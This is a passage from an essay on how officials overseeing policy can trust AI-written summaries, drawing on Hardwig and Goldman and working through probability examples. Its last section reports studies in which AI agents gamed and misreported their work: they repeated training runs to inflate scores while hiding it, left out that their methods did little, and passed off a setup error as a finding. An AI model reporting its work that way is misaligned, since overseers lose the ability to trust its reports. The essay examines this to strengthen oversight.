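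Trust can pass through several people, as when a family doctor recommends a heart specialist, but Hardwig argues that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. An AI summary that broadens a claim can fail to meet this condition. For example, the dulaglutide trial's published conclusion covered 26 weeks of treatment. If a model tells a health official that the drug "is effective", the official is relying on the researchers through the model, but the trial didn't give the researchers evidence for that broader claim.

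According to Hardwig, a layperson can question an expert and raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether an objection is any good. The important exception is evidence that the expert is biased, dishonest or under pressure. Such evidence matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He asked how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and identified five kinds of evidence. The table lists them, with ways an AI intermediary could help or hinder.

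| Goldman's cue | What AI can supply | What AI can remove |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Plain explanations of both sides | Who answered whose objections |
| Agreement from other experts | A quick search for their views | Whether those views are independent |
| Appraisals and credentials | Background on each expert | Names and affiliations |
| Interests and biases | A search for funding and conflicts | Funding details in the source |
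| Track record | A list of past predictions | The link between a claim and the person who made it |

Novices who can't follow an argument can still learn from watching a debate. Goldman points out that if one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns against giving much weight to how quickly and smoothly someone answers, since that may only show practice at debating. AI helpfully removes this misleading signal when it rewrites both sides in the same fluent style. But a short summary may also remove the useful evidence of who rebutted whom, by giving only each side's conclusion.

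Funding is often the easiest of these cues for a layperson to use. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. Readers can lose this cue if an AI summary leaves out the one sentence that names the funder.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone outside on the right day can see whether the prediction was correct. It is harder to judge a summarizer this way. A drug's success doesn't show that a summary matched the paper, so someone has to compare the two. Models also change quickly, so an older version's record is a weak guide to a new one.

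One objection to Goldman is that novices lack some of the expertise needed to use his cues well. This is a serious problem for judging who won a technical argument, but much less so for finding out who paid for a trial. AI briefings should therefore always include the cues that take the least expertise to use, such as funding sources and the names of critics.

### Is oversight weaker than it looks?

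The worry about overseers who rely on AI can be put as an argument:

1. The overseer cannot check the source text.
2. The AI's account errs in a consistent direction.
3. The decision depends on what the account changed or left out.
4. Therefore, oversight is weaker than it looks.

Overseers can check parts of an AI explanation without being experts in the field. Goldman distinguishes statements that only an expert can assess from those that anyone can. An official may be unable to judge a trial's statistics but can open the paper and find out how many people took part, how old they were and how long the trial lasted. Overseers usually lack the time to do this for every document, and a way of knowing which ones need it.

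They can also ask the AI follow-up questions, which can work very well. In Okumura's experiment with managers, one reminder to think about causes turned mostly incautious answers into mostly cautious ones. But the overseer has to know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of a shared cause won't ask about one, and a model that received only another model's summary may not have the answer. Agencies could partly address this by attaching the same questions to every briefing: who was studied, compared with what, for how long, who paid, and what would make the result wrong.

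The evidence is mixed on whether AI explanations err in a consistent direction. Several models broadened medical findings far more often than they narrowed them, but whether they made findings sound more or less certain depended on the model and the task.

Errors in AI explanations weaken oversight even when they are random, because the overseer can't tell which briefings are wrong. Consistent errors also push many decisions in the same direction. If AI briefings usually make treatments sound more widely useful than they are, a health service will tend to fund too many of them.

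If overseers know which way AI explanations tend to distort findings, they could try to correct for it, though this works better on average than in any one case. ChatGPT-4o gave 65 broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. It had broadened 48 of them, and the other 17 were already broad in the source, so a reader who assumed it had broadened all 65 would be wrong about 17. Even for the 48, the reader wouldn't know whether the missing limit was an age group, a dose or a 26-week period. If the direction of the distortion isn't consistent, there is no general correction to make.

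Human writers distort findings too, as the studies of university press releases found. An official may be better off reading an AI summary of a paper instead of a press release, but may be worse off if the summary replaces a specialist's briefing. If staff use AI to shorten the specialist's briefing, the official gets both the specialist's errors and the AI's.

Human advisers have some advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. They can say what they read and what they skipped, and they can remember the question next month. Colleagues know which advisers tend to exaggerate, and an adviser may lose their job over a serious mistake. But advisers also have careers and favorite projects, and may tell a minister what the minister wants to hear. A model has no career to protect, but it may still adapt its answer to the user, and its developer has commercial interests.

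The best-supported conclusion is that relying on AI explanations can weaken oversight when nobody in the office has read the source. It is less certain that oversight is weaker than overseers believe, because an official who treats an AI summary as a rough guide may ask for more evidence before a major decision. The evidence that readers overestimate how much they have understood is still limited, and hardly any of it concerns officials.

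### When many offices use one model

When several offices get their answer from the same model, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Even if a thousand followers agree with him, they add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

He shows this with probabilities. Let X mean that one adviser believes a claim H, and let Y mean that a second adviser believes it too. The strength of their combined support is

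P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last fraction measures how much evidence the second adviser's agreement adds. If the second adviser agrees with the first just as often when H is false as when it is true, the fraction is 1, which means the agreement adds nothing. This holds even if the second adviser copies the first only 80% of the time. The agreement adds evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to disagree when the first is wrong.

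Suppose three offices want to know whether a study supports a stricter limit on lead in water, and they start with even odds. A careful reader says yes 90% of the time when the study does support it and 30% of the time when it doesn't. One yes multiplies the odds by three, raising the probability from 50% to 75%. Three independent readers who all say yes multiply the odds by 27, raising the probability to 96%. If all three offices pass on the same yes from one model that is as reliable as a careful reader, the probability is still only 75%.

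Real offices would fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and users ask different questions. But the variation can be small. In Wu and Xiao's tests, for example, DeepSeek kept repeating many of its errors.

Models from different companies may make different mistakes, but policymakers can't assume that they do. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Models that answer without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. None of the models spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more readily. The survey covered research ideas, not summaries, but policymakers who consult several models would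 be poorly served if all of them tended to overlook the possibility that an effect doesn't exist.

Offices that rely on people rather than AI for explanations also share errors. Goldman notes that experts in one field very often learn from the same people, and officials in different departments may all have read the same news story. Errors from a shared model are easier to fix, because correcting one prompt or tool can help every office that uses it.

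Offices that rely on the same AI model risk all making the same mistake. Suppose each of 50 offices has a 10% chance of missing a certain caveat. If their errors are independent, about five will miss it on average, and the other 45 can warn them. If they all rely on one model's explanation, there is a 90% chance that none of them miss it and a 10% chance that all 50 do. The average number of errors is the same, but if all 50 miss the caveat, no office can warn the others.

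### How one wrong number can reverse an approval

A small change in a briefing can reverse a decision even when everyone else does their job properly. Suppose a regulator approves an AI model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5%. About 20% of similar models have turned out to be dangerous. According to a technical report, a safety test flags 60% of dangerous models. It also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones and clears the other 95%.

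An AI summary applies the 95% to the wrong group, so the regulator reads that the test finds 95% of dangerous models. The model under review then passes the test. The table shows what would happen if 1,000 such models took the test. All the figures are invented.

| | Test in the report | Test in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 120 | 190 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 80 | 10 |
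| Safe models flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Safe models that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 80/840 = 9.5% | 10/770 = 1.3% |

The regulator calculates a risk of 1.3% and approves the model, although the real risk is 9.5%, nearly twice the limit. The original report described the test accurately, the approval rule was sensible, and the regulator's arithmetic was right.

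The general formula is

risk = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test finds, and f is the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. With p at 20% and f at 5%, the risk is exactly 5% when the test finds 80% of dangerous models. An error in the summary reverses the decision only if it moves s from one side of 80% to the other.

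| True detection rate | Rate in the summary | True risk | Risk the regulator calculates | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 9.5% | 7.3% | Rejected either way |
| 60% | 95% | 9.5% | 1.3% | Wrongly approved |
| 85% | 95% | 3.8% | 1.3% | Approved either way |
| 95% | 60% | 1.3% | 9.5% | Wrongly rejected |

The starting risk matters too. If only 5% of similar models were dangerous, even a test that found 60% of them would leave a risk of about 2.2%, and the regulator could approve the model whichever figure was in the summary. The third premise, that the decision depends on what the summary got wrong, is therefore false in many cases. Overseers can decide what to check by asking which number would have to change, and by how much, to change their decision.

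Looking up the detection rate in the report would take a few minutes, and general suspicion of AI is a poor substitute for doing so. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 25% chance that the summary is wrong and the true detection rate is 60%. The calculated risk after a pass then rises from 1.3% to 3.5%, still low enough for approval. The regulator would have to put the chance of an error at about 43% before rejecting the model.

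Besides checking the number, the regulator needs to know what the testers counted as "dangerous", since technical terms can shift in meaning when AI explains them to outsiders. The 60% also applies only to the kinds of dangerous models the researchers tried the test on.

### When AI reports on its own work

Overseers have a harder problem when an AI system does the technical work and also writes the report. There may be no independent source text to compare with the report, only code, logs and data that an official can't read. It may be unclear whether the chain of trust Hardwig describes ends with a person who has the evidence.

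The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could discover a new method for training language models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips. The goal was to match the gains from a method people had recently published, which the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of those gains after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

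The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. The models' records show they both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

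Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Even a faithful summary would mislead a policymaker, because the write-up itself leaves this out. The policymaker might conclude that AI can already make research breakthroughs on its own, which would affect decisions about how urgently to regulate it.

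Models can also report their own errors as findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tested AI on Epoch AI's everyday work, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake in a test of whether a model could help build a weapon might lead an official to conclude that the model was less capable, and so safer, than it was.

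A November follow-up on newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

An AI report for overseers can get every number right and still put the most important result in an appendix, where a second model writing a one-page briefing is likely to drop it. Asking a model to review its own report offers little protection if it favors its own work. The survey that Evans describes also found that AI judges agreed only weakly with experts about research ideas. Training a model on scientists' ratings brought it close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, so this limitation may not last.

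As models improve, their mistakes can become harder for a non-expert to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score but completed only 3% of the tasks in full. An official without expertise can reject an unusable report but may accept a polished one that is missing a detail.

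Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections. The agents also kept a ledger that traced each of their 1.92 million reported figures to its output file. Most of the studies used small open models, so a checker could test the results by rerunning the code.

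A ledger of this kind lets a specialist confirm a number quickly, but it won't expose selective reporting if it covers only the numbers in the paper. To catch the repeated runs in Owen and Bye's test, it would have to list every run, including the ones the agent didn't report. An overseer without technical training could then ask how many times the AI tried this and what happened the other times.

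Developers could also publish how often a model's account of its work matches the record of what it did. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says users can delegate to the model with more confidence and trust its judgment. OpenAI has an interest in people believing this, so by Goldman's standards the statement alone is weak evidence. Overseers would learn more from a measured error rate, especially if it counted omitted failures as well as false statements and came from someone other than the developer.
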